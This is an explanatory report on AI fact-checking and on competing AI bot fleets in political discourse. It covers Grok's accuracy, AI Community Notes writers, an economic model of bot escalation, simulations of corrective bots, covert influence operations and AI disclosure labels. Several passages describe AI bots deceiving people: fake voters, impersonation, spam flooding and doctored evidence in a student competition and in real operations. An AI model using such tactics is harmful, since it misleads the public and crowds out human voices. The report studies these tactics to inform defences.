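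Good evidence can help AI models check facts more accurately. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. As the title indicates, the models did poorly without selected evidence. Grok often gives readers no way to check its evidence. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

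AI fact-checks of breaking news are especially risky because reliable evidence may not exist yet. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) lists confident falsehoods from Grok about the Bondi Beach attack in Australia, the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran, but still thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts. Newer models probably do better than Grok-3, but they still can't look up facts that nobody has reported.

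### Do readers accept a bot from the other side?

People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. Renault and colleagues also found that members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

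In a July 2026 experiment, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo tested the effect of political sympathy more directly. They built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and took a left-leaning perspective, and the other did the same on the right. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used both bots, each for half of the headlines. In the second, 293 people chose which bot to use.

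| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, both bots assigned | Average change in trust, bot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot correctly called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot correctly called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot wrongly called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot wrongly called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A bot with opposing politics lowered participants' trust in false headlines about as much as one that shared their politics. The bot's political leaning mattered only for true headlines that were unwelcome to the participant's side, and the difference was small. Yet when given a choice, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

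We can't tell from these results how people respond when partisan bots reach partisan verdicts. Both bots had to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and all the false headlines came from such sites. Each bot was therefore right at least 80% of the time, and participants mostly got the same verdict in different political styles. The bots also had no public reputation. Grok has a famous and politically active owner, Elon Musk, which may explain why its name divided people in the other experiment.

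The table also shows the risk of letting people rely on whichever bot they like. A mistaken "false" verdict reduced trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it, and the person who asked has no second opinion unless they look for one.

### How an AI-written note reaches readers

Community Notes adds that second opinion before most readers see anything. X opened the system to AI notewriters in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the system at X's parent company, explain how it works:

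1. Users show that they doubt a post, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok about it. X collects these posts in feeds, which range from about 430 posts a day with the most demand to about 24,000 with the least.
2. An AI notewriter takes a post from a feed, looks for evidence and either drafts a short note with a link or declines to write one.
3. Human contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The rating form tells them that an AI wrote it.
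4. An algorithm scores the note from these ratings, and X shows it under the post if the score is high enough. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings.

X limits spam by tying the number of notes a notewriter may submit each day to a score based on its record. The score is the number of notes raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by all recent notes except undecided ones with few ratings. A notewriter that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. An operator therefore gains more by skipping doubtful cases than by answering everything.

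The scoring rule does not simply count votes. As Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain, the algorithm uses past ratings to estimate a number for each rater. Negative numbers tend to indicate left-leaning raters and positive numbers right-leaning ones. The algorithm then separates the support that raters' viewpoints can explain from the support that they can't. A simplified version is

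*rating* = 0.5 + *h* + (*s* × *r*)

where a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The rater's viewpoint is *r*, which we can set at −1 for the left and +1 for the right. The note's slant is *s*, and *h* is the helpfulness score that decides whether the note appears. Suppose ten people rate each of two notes about the rumour that polling stations have run out of ballots:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Total | Slant (*s*) | Score (*h*) |
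|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All stations are open", with a link to the official notice | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Another lie to stop you voting" | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |

The second note is more popular but scores zero because the raters' politics explain all of its support. The real algorithm also adjusts for raters who are usually generous or harsh, and it lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

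This rule makes it hard for one party to publish attacks on the other. But it measures agreement, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. If one side rejects a true correction, the correction fails in the same way as the partisan attack in the example.

Notes that do appear seem to slow the spread of false posts. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and others, who found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note.

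### What raters think of AI notes

Li and Bakker tested their own AI notewriter on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from ordinary contributors. The notewriter rejected 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9% because it lacked evidence.

Raters scored the AI's notes higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. They were more likely to say that the AI's notes cited good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. The most distinctive complaint about the AI's notes was that they were unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

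Even so, only 13.1% of the AI's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. X gave the AI a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most human notes arrived first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street, appears to contradict this. It found that 18.0% of notes from 24 AI accounts reached helpful status over seven months, more than double the human rate. But that comparison included all human notes, many of which may have been on posts that few people rated. Li and Bakker's comparison on the same posts tests the writing better, though R Street's better shows what AI accounts achieve across the platform.

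### DiResta's notewriter

DiResta built a notewriter for the 2026 midterms to answer recurring election rumours. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

The bot can easily check when polling stations close. It has more trouble with a video that supposedly shows fraud that morning, because somebody has to find out what happened and publish it where the bot can read it. Many websites block bots, including those of state and local governments. Officials may also explain an incident on Facebook or X, where the bot often can't read the post. It must then wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the information elsewhere. Buying access to posts on X would help, but DiResta complains of "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

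An accurate note can still fail to win approval. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim came from a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the site was updating its results. The news agency, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegations of fraud. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026), X displayed none of the fifty notes that contributors submitted on the claim.

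DiResta also found that X runs the six AI notewriters that dominate the system. A few months earlier, Indicator (2026), a publication about digital deception, had found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May, but it described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues have since published details of X's program, the Community Writer, which operates through several accounts. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that reached helpful status.

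The Community Writer follows the same submission rules as outside notewriters, X has released its code, and raters can reject anything it writes. But it drafts notes with two versions of Grok, so a reader who asks Grok and another who waits for a note may both get an answer from the same family of models. The Community Writer also gives X some influence over what gets corrected, because raters can only approve notes that have been written.

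### The price of agreement

In Wack and Warren's final sample of 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about, contributors wrote at least one note on 15.6%, but only 3.3% had a visible note. When a note appeared, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Bobek and colleagues, using older data, found a median of 21 hours between a post and its first helpful note.

A late note can still reach many more people than an answer that comes in a minute, because readers who never open the replies don't see the answer. Suppose a post eventually gets 100,000 views, and a note would appear only for the last 20,000. Even if the post has only a 3.3% chance of getting a note, the expected number of views with a note is 0.033 × 20,000 = 660, compared with 44 views for the median Grok answer. The comparison is rough, because a popular post attracts many questions and a few of Grok's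 answers have large audiences.

AI has made notes easier to write, but people still have to rate them. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings. The Community Writer saves volunteers' time by deleting its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. But the program can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings, so a note on a divisive subject may disappear before enough people have judged it.

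Grok may also draw volunteers away. Another article from Indicator (2026) describes Zhou and Hou's estimate of how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. Something else could have caused the shortfall, and AI notewriters have since helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%. But if Grok's quick answers reduce the number of raters, more AI notewriters can't replace them.

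The drawback of the agreement rule is clearest on political posts. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote notes on 20.2% of posts about politics and government, but only 2.7% had a note that won approval and became visible. For posts about technology, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%. So about one in seven political posts with a note had a visible one, compared with one in three technology posts.

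The midterms produced a similar result. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no note and only 13 posts had been corrected, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) argue in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising subjects. X could publish more notes by requiring less agreement, but more of them would then be accepted by only one side.

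Requiring approval does not always stop mistakes from spreading either. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that wrongly disputed the date of a "No Kings" protest video and led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. People shared a screenshot of the note before raters had finished judging it.

X has begun to combine the two approaches. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that when a contributor requests a note, an AI now drafts one, which contributors can rate and help improve. This saves people the time of writing a first draft, but the note still needs raters' agreement.

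If a rumour about ballots spreads on election morning, a note that appears 7.3 hours after the first question may come too late for many voters. Grok could answer in time if the election office had posted a notice that software could read. Letting bots read official pages would be an easy improvement and would also help notewriters. It would not have helped in Los Angeles, where the facts were available but the raters could not agree on them.

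## Do opposing bot fleets escalate?

Operators of opposing bot fleets have good reason to escalate when posts cost little, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In a simple economic model, when posting costs less, both fleets post more, neither gains anything, and people have a smaller share of the feed. Most simulations of corrective bots don't let one side react to the other. When French and Russian fake accounts fought each other in 2020, it was clearer that they changed tactics than that they raced to post more, and people ran the accounts on both sides.

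### What would count as escalation

Escalation means that each side does more because the other side has. In the thread about the ballots, it could affect volume, speed or tactics:

| What escalates | How it might happen | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | The operation repeats the rumour from 50 more accounts, and the civic group's bot answers every copy | Both fleets post more each day, and people write a smaller share of the thread |
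| Speed | Each side tries to get its reply in first | The time between a post and the opposing reply falls from minutes to seconds |
| Tactics | The civic group invents local voters to match the operation's fake ones | More of the posts use false identities, doctored evidence or personal abuse |

Faster replies are risky because the easiest way to speed up is to drop human review. Reviewers of the Polish counterspeech bot had 45 minutes for each draft, and a fleet built to answer within seconds could not have human reviewers.

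Two fleets can also grow without escalating. Both will probably post more as an election approaches, even if neither responds to the other. To show escalation, researchers would need to see one fleet's increase follow the other's, and ideally compare it with a similar topic or region where one of the fleets had no opponent.

### Why cheap posts fill the feed

Suppose two fleets compete for attention that is worth *V* to either of them. Each gets a share of it equal to its share of their combined posts, and each post costs *c*. If one fleet publishes *x* posts and the other publishes *y*, the first fleet's profit is

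*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*

The fleet keeps adding posts until one more would cost as much as the extra attention is worth, which happens when

*V* × *y* / (*x* + *y*)² = *c*

The two fleets are alike, so they end up publishing the same number of posts. Setting *y* equal to *x* gives *V* / (4*x*) = *c*, so each fleet publishes *V* / (4*c*).

If *V* is 4,000 and a post costs 1, each fleet publishes 1,000 posts. If AI cuts the cost to 0.1, each publishes 10,000. Each fleet still gets half of the attention and still spends 1,000, so neither gains from cheaper posts. The people using the platform are worse off, because if they write 2,000 posts, their share of the feed falls from half to about 9%.

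The operators of both fleets would earn more if they agreed to publish fewer posts. At a cost of 1 per post, each could publish 500, keep half of the attention and make a profit of 1,500 instead of 1,000. But if one kept to 500, the other could raise its profit to about 1,670 by publishing 914. Someone would have to enforce the agreement, and covert operators are unlikely to sign one.

In this version, human posts take up space but draw no attention away from the bots. In a more realistic version, a fleet's share of attention is *x* / (*x* + *y* + 2,000), where 2,000 is the number of human posts. With that version, we can also compare an operation that faces an honest fleet with one that has no opponent.

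| Cost per post | Operation's posts | Honest fleet's posts | People's share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no opposing fleet | 828 | 0 | 71% |
| 1, with an opposing fleet | 618 | 618 | 62% |
| 0.1, no opposing fleet | 6,944 | 0 | 22% |
| 0.1, with an opposing fleet | 9,916 | 9,916 | 9% |

When posts are expensive, opposition makes the operation post less, because the attention it can still get no longer justifies the cost. When posts are cheap, opposition makes it post 43% more. Even then, about three-quarters of the additional bot posts come from the honest fleet, so a group worried about bots crowding out people has more reason to worry about its own bots than about the operation's extra posts.

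The model leaves out several things that would restrain a real fleet. A platform can limit how often an account posts. It can also detect and remove accounts, which raises the cost of posting because the operator has to replace them. Readers may tire of a feed full of bots and leave, which reduces *V* and therefore the number of posts worth publishing.

Each extra post may also attract less attention than the last. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Competing Camps in a Social Network* includes these diminishing returns in a more elaborate model of two camps trying to sway a network. Suppose that, in the simple two-fleet model, a fleet needs four times as many posts to double its pull on readers. Each fleet then publishes half as many posts as before, 500 at the higher cost and 5,000 at the lower one. A tenfold fall in cost still produces a tenfold rise in posts.

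The same work on competing camps also considers a camp that tries to make its opponent spend as much as possible, leaving the opponent less for channels such as mass media advertising. An influence operation could do this by baiting a civic group into rebutting many trivial falsehoods that nobody would otherwise have read.

### Seven million posts for simulated voters

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a 2025 student competition in which 108 teams from 18 Australian universities ran fleets of AI bots on the same platform for four weeks, trying to influence a fictional presidential election. The organisers assigned the teams alternately to the two candidates, and each team could run up to 40 bots. The voters were 4,000 AI-driven characters who read posts, wrote their own and sometimes changed their minds.

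The teams' bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. Among 44 participants who described their strategy afterwards, seven said they had switched to spam. Some had planned subtle influence, then realised that the scoring favoured volume. Teams earned points for likes and reposts, so they would have had a reason to spam even without rivals. This makes the switch to spam weak evidence of escalation, although many real platforms also reward engagement.

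Some students did adapt their tactics to their opponents. *Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) reports that some teams flooded individual voters with messages to drown out competitors, and others gained an advantage by posting while rival teams were offline. The bots moved the election result by almost two percentage points, a small effect for seven million posts. However, the two candidates had similar numbers of teams, so much of their influence may have cancelled out. The winning team identified undecided voters and concentrated on them.

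The competition may also have made its participants more comfortable with deception. Beforehand, students mostly agreed that they would feel guilt and regret if they deliberately spread misinformation, but afterwards they agreed much less. Only 83 of the 256 students who answered the first survey answered the second, and everyone knew that the voters were not real. Still, practice might also make people who run a fleet for a good cause less reluctant to deceive.

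### Are honest fleets at a disadvantage?

Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why well-meaning swarms could not simply counter malicious ones in a "symmetrical arms race". Social media often rewards outrage, fear and group identity, so manipulative posts tend to spread further than civil or nuanced ones. Honest groups also can't use deception, impersonation or emotional exploitation without giving up the principles that distinguish them from their opponents.

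The contest model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose each of the operation's posts attracts twice as much attention as an honest post, and each honest post costs twice as much because a person checks it. If only the two fleets compete, the honest one gets a fifth of the attention instead of half.

The persuasion experiments count against part of the argument. Factual claims accounted for much of the persuasion, and telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. An honest fleet can therefore be as persuasive as a dishonest one to people who read its posts. However, the researchers decided what each participant would see, so the results don't measure how far an honest post would spread. An honest fleet's disadvantage in reach could still be as large as Schroeder and colleagues fear.

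The student competition offers mixed evidence on outrage. Criticism of a candidate drew more engagement than praise, but Mackey-Laws also reports that most teams avoided hateful or openly offensive content and preferred reasonable-sounding posts, often with misleading statistics or under the name of a fake news outlet. If real readers behave like the simulated ones, an honest group loses more by refusing to deceive than by avoiding outrage.

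Deception is especially useful for making an opinion look popular. A thousand bots posing as voters with missing ballots look like a thousand witnesses, whereas a thousand labelled bots from one civic group count as one source. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to be swayed more by what their peers seem to think than by evidence. *Carthago Delenda Est* (Low, Fung and colleagues, 2024) simulates a similar effect. Its users are more likely to adopt a view that appears to have many supporters, and rival bots compete to make their own views look popular. The simulation treats true and false messages alike, so it can't show whether the truth would help an honest fleet to resist.

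Honesty also has a cost when the dispute is about how far to go instead of what happened. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, study influencers who each want to bring an audience to a particular position. In one of their examples, the audience simply averages two messages on a scale from 0 to 6. Suppose one side wants the audience at 2 and the other wants it at 4:

1. If both sides argue for what they want, the audience ends up at 3.
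2. If the side at 4 stays candid, the other can argue for 0 and bring the audience to exactly 2.
3. The side at 4 then does best by arguing for 6, which brings the audience back to 3.

Wu and colleagues prove that when all the influencers want different outcomes, at most one of them will stop short of the extreme. Two opposing sides can both exaggerate as far as possible and leave the audience where it would have been if neither had. This clearly explains how tactics could escalate, but it assumes that the audience averages whatever it hears. Exaggerating would reduce an influencer's sway over readers who distrust extreme claims. The model also fits factual disputes poorly, because there is no middle position on, for example, whether a polling station is open.

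Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome exposure, because news of manipulation can cause as much confusion as successful deception. If an operator wants people to distrust everything in their feeds, a visible fight between two bot fleets helps that operator even if the other side has the better arguments.

Competing on volume is therefore a poor idea for an honest group. The case against a few well-placed replies is much weaker, since they can rely on facts and don't need to make a view look popular.

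### Simulations of corrective bots

In *Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) put malicious and corrective bots on the same simulated network, which they call MADD. They based its ordinary users on about 100 real X accounts from each of six communities, such as politics and sports. In each community, 15% of accounts were malicious bots and 5% were corrective ones. A malicious bot could act up to 18 times in a run and a corrective bot up to 12.

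The corrective bots either cited facts or told stories, such as a committee member's account of protecting a frightened witness. In the business, politics and technology communities, early correction with facts reduced the number of people spreading the falsehood more than early correction with stories. The two approaches worked about equally well in education and sports, and neither had much effect in entertainment. Correction that started in the middle of a run or later had little effect in most communities, and it sometimes made matters worse in politics and business.

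Some of the early bots' advantage may come from correcting for longer rather than from starting sooner. Each run had 72 steps. Early correction began at step 12 and late correction at step 48, so the early bots had 60 steps and the late ones had 24.

MADD tells us little about escalation because Qiao and colleagues never varied the ratio of malicious to corrective bots, as they acknowledge. The bots also follow fixed schedules and don't respond to one another. We can get some idea of what a larger fight would do from the formula for a user's resistance to disinformation, which runs from 0 to 1. With their chosen settings, resistance changes by

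0.5 × (1 − *e*^(−0.5*C*)) − 0.5 × (1 − *e*^(−0.5*D*))

where *C* is the combined strength of the corrections a user has seen and *D* is that of the falsehoods. If *C* is 1 and *D* is 2, resistance falls by about 0.12. If both sides send ten times as much, it falls by only about 0.003. In MADD, then, two floods would nearly cancel each other out, but only because the researchers chose a formula with that property. It leaves no room for readers to become confused or give up.

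Another simulation, *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (Boots, 2026), compared six responses to false claims about a company. It used 1,000 simulated people and varied the type of network and the level of algorithmic amplification.

| Response | Share of people who believed the claim at its peak | Share who ever passed it on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 77.5% |
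| Prebunking alone | 78.9% | 74.3% |
| Corrections from trusted third parties | 49.2% | 37.2% |
| Company statement to everyone | 46.5% | 57.3% |
| Company correction once the claim had spread | 34.5% | 47.5% |
| Prebunking, trusted third parties and rapid correction | 24.2% | 18.0% |

The company's late correction kept the peak fairly low, but 37.7% of the people it corrected later believed the claim again, compared with only 6.8% of those corrected by trusted third parties. The combined strategy contained the claim in 89 of 90 runs and held up well when the platform amplified the claim. These results favour preparation and credible messengers over the quantity of replies. However, Boots ran each combination of conditions only five times and did not calibrate the strength of each response to real data.

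The false claim also stays the same throughout these runs. A real operation could change its story after a correction, for example from faulty products to dishonest executives, but Boots leaves this for future work. The simulation therefore can't show whether a good defence would provoke a stronger attack.

Researchers could run a better test of escalation by adapting either of two existing simulators. *BotVerse* (Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a simulated network in which 150 AI agents spread disinformation among 350 sceptical ones and argue with them at length in reply threads. The network has no opposing fleet yet, and the demonstration does not report how many agents changed their minds. *IO Factory* (2026) describes a simulator that changes a civilian's opinion only after that civilian has seen an operator's post on the platform. Researchers could add a second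 fleet to either simulator, vary its size and let both fleets adjust to each other.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has a long record of bots undoing one another's work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of an article, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years.

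Bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller proportion of their edits were reverts, although news coverage presented these numbers as a war between bots. Bots typically took about a month to respond to each other, partly because Wikipedia's rules usually made them wait ten seconds between edits and partly because they worked through articles in sequence. The number of reverts between bots rose over the decade, but this looks more like poor coordination than escalation, because most came from bots that maintained links between language editions, which had slightly different naming rules.

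*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) goes further and concludes that the overwhelming majority of these supposed fights were routine or even collaborative work. It illustrates the mistake with Addbot, which reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in about 20 days in March 2013. Addbot was deleting links that Wikipedia had moved to a central database, and its operator had gotten approval beforehand. Tsvetkova et al.'s data end before Addbot's work, but under their method, its reverts would have counted as an enormous conflict.

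Anyone who measures escalation between bot fleets by counting replies without reading them could make the same error. If a civic group's bot posted updated lists of polling stations under its own earlier replies, its reply count would be high even though it wasn't arguing with anyone.

Wikipedia's bots also worked under rules that an influence operation would evade. Operators had to apply for approval of a specific task and answer complaints, and any administrator could block a bot that malfunctioned or went beyond its task. The lack of conflict among Wikipedia's bots is encouraging evidence for such rules, but it is little help in predicting what happens between fleets whose operators have opposing goals and hide their identities.

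### Changing the subject instead of arguing

A fleet can also compete for attention without replying to anyone. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that people posting for the Chinese government under false identities mostly avoided arguments. They praised China and the Communist Party's revolutionary history, and changed the subject. Many journalists and activists had believed that the government paid these posters to argue for its policies. The researchers estimated that the posters wrote as many as 448 million comments a year, according to Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public*.

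The contest model describes dilution, in which bots flood a topic with unrelated content, better than it describes debate, because posts in the model win attention whatever they contain. Dilution could also escalate without any visible quarrel. If two fleets flooded the same topic, the only sign would be that people found it harder to see one another's posts.

The Chinese case shows that a government with great resources preferred distraction to argument, but it doesn't show that distraction changed what people believed. The government could also censor posts, which a civic group can't do. An honest version of dilution might fill local feeds with accurate polling hours. Readers would see fewer copies of the rumour, but also fewer posts from voters, including any reporting a real problem at a polling station.

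### Two covert operations in the Central African Republic

None of these studies observed two AI fleets competing to influence real readers. The closest real-world case is in Graphika's *More-Troll Kombat*, a report on fake accounts that Facebook removed in December 2020. One network was linked to people associated with the French military, and its opponent was linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who founded the Internet Research Agency. People ran both networks, although the French one used some AI-generated profile pictures.

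The French accounts began in 2019 by posting about several subjects, including France's contribution to peace in the region. In October of that year, Facebook exposed earlier networks linked to Prigozhin, and the French accounts that focused on the Central African Republic turned almost entirely to attacking "Russian trolls". One fake account created a group to fight fake news. The Russian accounts, which were also fake, later began to accuse the French ones of being fake.

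The two operations came to resemble each other, and both supported false accusations with doctored evidence. A Prigozhin company had sponsored a cartoon in which a Russian bear rescues an African lion from hyenas representing France and the United States. The French operation responded with a cartoon about Russian trolls and their manager, who appears to be an alcoholic. The French operation had been set up partly to expose disinformation but was now producing it, as CounterCloud later did in its tests.

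There is less evidence that either operation expanded in response to the other. The Russian operation created more than 40 accounts and pages focused on the country between January and March 2020, after the French campaign had begun. Graphika thinks the operation was probably replacing accounts that Facebook had removed, rather than retaliating.

Few people seem to have paid attention. The French group against fake news had 34 followers, and when both sides posted in one popular local group, their posts typically got one like or none. Daily Sabah reports that Ben Nimmo, then Graphika's head of investigations, thought neither side had built a significant audience in the country, although one Russian page about its president had 50,000 followers. Despite the small audience, the quarrel continued until Facebook removed both networks. AI agents could keep up a similar quarrel for much longer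 because they don't need wages or lose interest.

### Limiting a contest

Posting limits on individual accounts are easy to write but hard to make effective. Wikipedia's ten-second rule would still allow a bot 8,640 posts a day. Doppelgänger spread its 150,000 quote-posts over three days and more than 1,000 accounts, an average of at most about 50 per account per day. A limit strict enough to stop that would also restrict some people who post often. Limits on each operator would work better, but a platform can apply them only if it knows which accounts each operator runs.

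An honest fleet that identifies itself is much easier to limit, and limiting it alone would still help. In the version of the contest model with human posts, if each post costs 0.1 and the honest fleet may publish only 100, the operation publishes about 7,070 posts instead of 9,916, and people's share of the feed is 22% instead of 9%. But the honest fleet gets only about 1% of the attention, so its posts need to be where readers of the rumour will see them.

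Making it harder to post would restrain both sides. Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees to deter bot fleets, but a fee per account does little to deter accounts that post often. At a hypothetical $8 a month, an account that posts 50 times a day pays about half a cent per post. A fee per post would have more effect, but ordinary people would have to pay it too. Requiring proof that a person is behind each account could reduce the number of bots, but many people lack identity documents, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues propose letting verified people post without revealing their names, though criminals can hijack verified accounts.

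A platform could instead make flooding less rewarding by ignoring likes and reposts from probable bots when it ranks posts or shares revenue. In the two-fleet model, halving the value of the attention halves the number of posts. Ignoring these likes would also weaken the tactic of one student team, which had its 39 other bots like each new post within minutes to push it up the trending page. The platform would sometimes mistake a burst of real enthusiasm for a bot fleet, so people would need a way to appeal.

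Defenders can also restrain themselves. Schroeder and colleagues want defensive agents to favour precision over volume, under independent oversight. A civic group could apply this by having its bot reply once to a false claim in each thread and never answer the operation's response. This would let the operation have the last word but leave it fewer new posts to react to.

One reply can easily get lost among hundreds of others, so this rule works best if the platform guarantees that the correction stays visible. Community Notes attaches an approved note to the post itself, where an operation can't bury it by adding replies. The operation can still repeat the rumour in new posts, and each copy may need its own note.

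## Must an arguing AI say what it is and whom it speaks for?

An AI that argues in public should say that it is an AI and name whoever it speaks for. Since August 2026, EU law has generally required AIs to disclose that they are AIs, and the European Commission reads the law as also requiring AI agents to say whom they speak for. Telling readers that an AI wrote a message seems to make it only slightly less persuasive, though naming the operator may reduce its persuasiveness more. Covert operators will mostly ignore these rules, and the watermarks meant to help catch them work worst on short factual replies.

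### Four disclosures

The account that rebuts the rumour about missing ballots could leave its readers unaware of four different things.

| What the account discloses | What readers might otherwise wrongly believe | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | That the writer has lived through something, such as being turned away from a polling station | The AI agent that copied a real activist's style on Telegram |
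| Who operates the account | That the speaker is a neighbour or fellow citizen | The Chinese company whose staff posed as Americans worried about data centres |
| Who pays | That the operator is arguing from conviction | The French advertising agency whose news sites took opposite sides for different audiences |
| Which other accounts the operator runs | That many people independently agree | Doppelgänger's network of more than 1,000 accounts |

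An account can make one of these disclosures and still deceive people about the others. If Doppelgänger labelled every account "AI", readers could still think a thousand separate users had set their assistants to work on the same cause. A consultant's bot could name the consultant but not the political party that hired their firm. An office full of people posting under false names has no AI to disclose, but readers would still want the other three disclosures.

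Which disclosure matters most depends on the message. If a post claims to come from a witness, readers most need to know whether a person wrote it, but if it argues about electricity prices, they most need to know whose interests it serves. The civic group's bot could make all four disclosures in its reply: "AI reply from the Voters' League, paid for by members. This is our only account."

### Does a label weaken the argument?

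The most direct test comes from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and the third was told nothing about the author. The text was the same for every group.

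On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |

The first comparison matters more for a rebuttal bot, because most posts on social media don't say whether a person or an AI wrote them. The data don't rule out a small penalty, but a penalty of 1.73 points would still be less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

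Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it. It may have changed so little partly because readers of the unlabelled message were already unsure about its source. Only 39% of them thought a person had written it, while 31% thought an AI had.

Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues also chose subjects on which few people had firm views, and their label, "expert AI model", is flattering. A plain "automated account" label might do worse, particularly in a hostile thread. The researchers expect the AI label to put people off more if AI messages come to rely on personal, human-sounding appeals instead of evidence.

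A study in *PNAS Nexus* found much the same in conversation (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*). Each of 955 people described a belief that most experts would reject, and GPT-4o argued against it over two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". With either label, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in other unsupported ideas by about 6. This is a weaker test of labels, because only 45% of those who were told "expert" later described their partner as human.

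Some earlier research points the other way. In 2023, Karinshak and others compared vaccination messages written by people with messages written by GPT-3, an early language model. People found the AI's messages more persuasive unless a label clearly marked them as AI-generated, according to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026). *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that people liked the AI label less than labels naming human authorities such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

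These findings can be reconciled. The vaccine study measured people's opinions of the messages, and a message can change people's minds even when they think less of it. In another experiment in the survey, people judged a source less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. The health agency is also a demanding comparison because, unlike most social media accounts, it is a well-known institution. An election office could use both kinds of label, saying that an AI wrote the reply and that the office endorses it.

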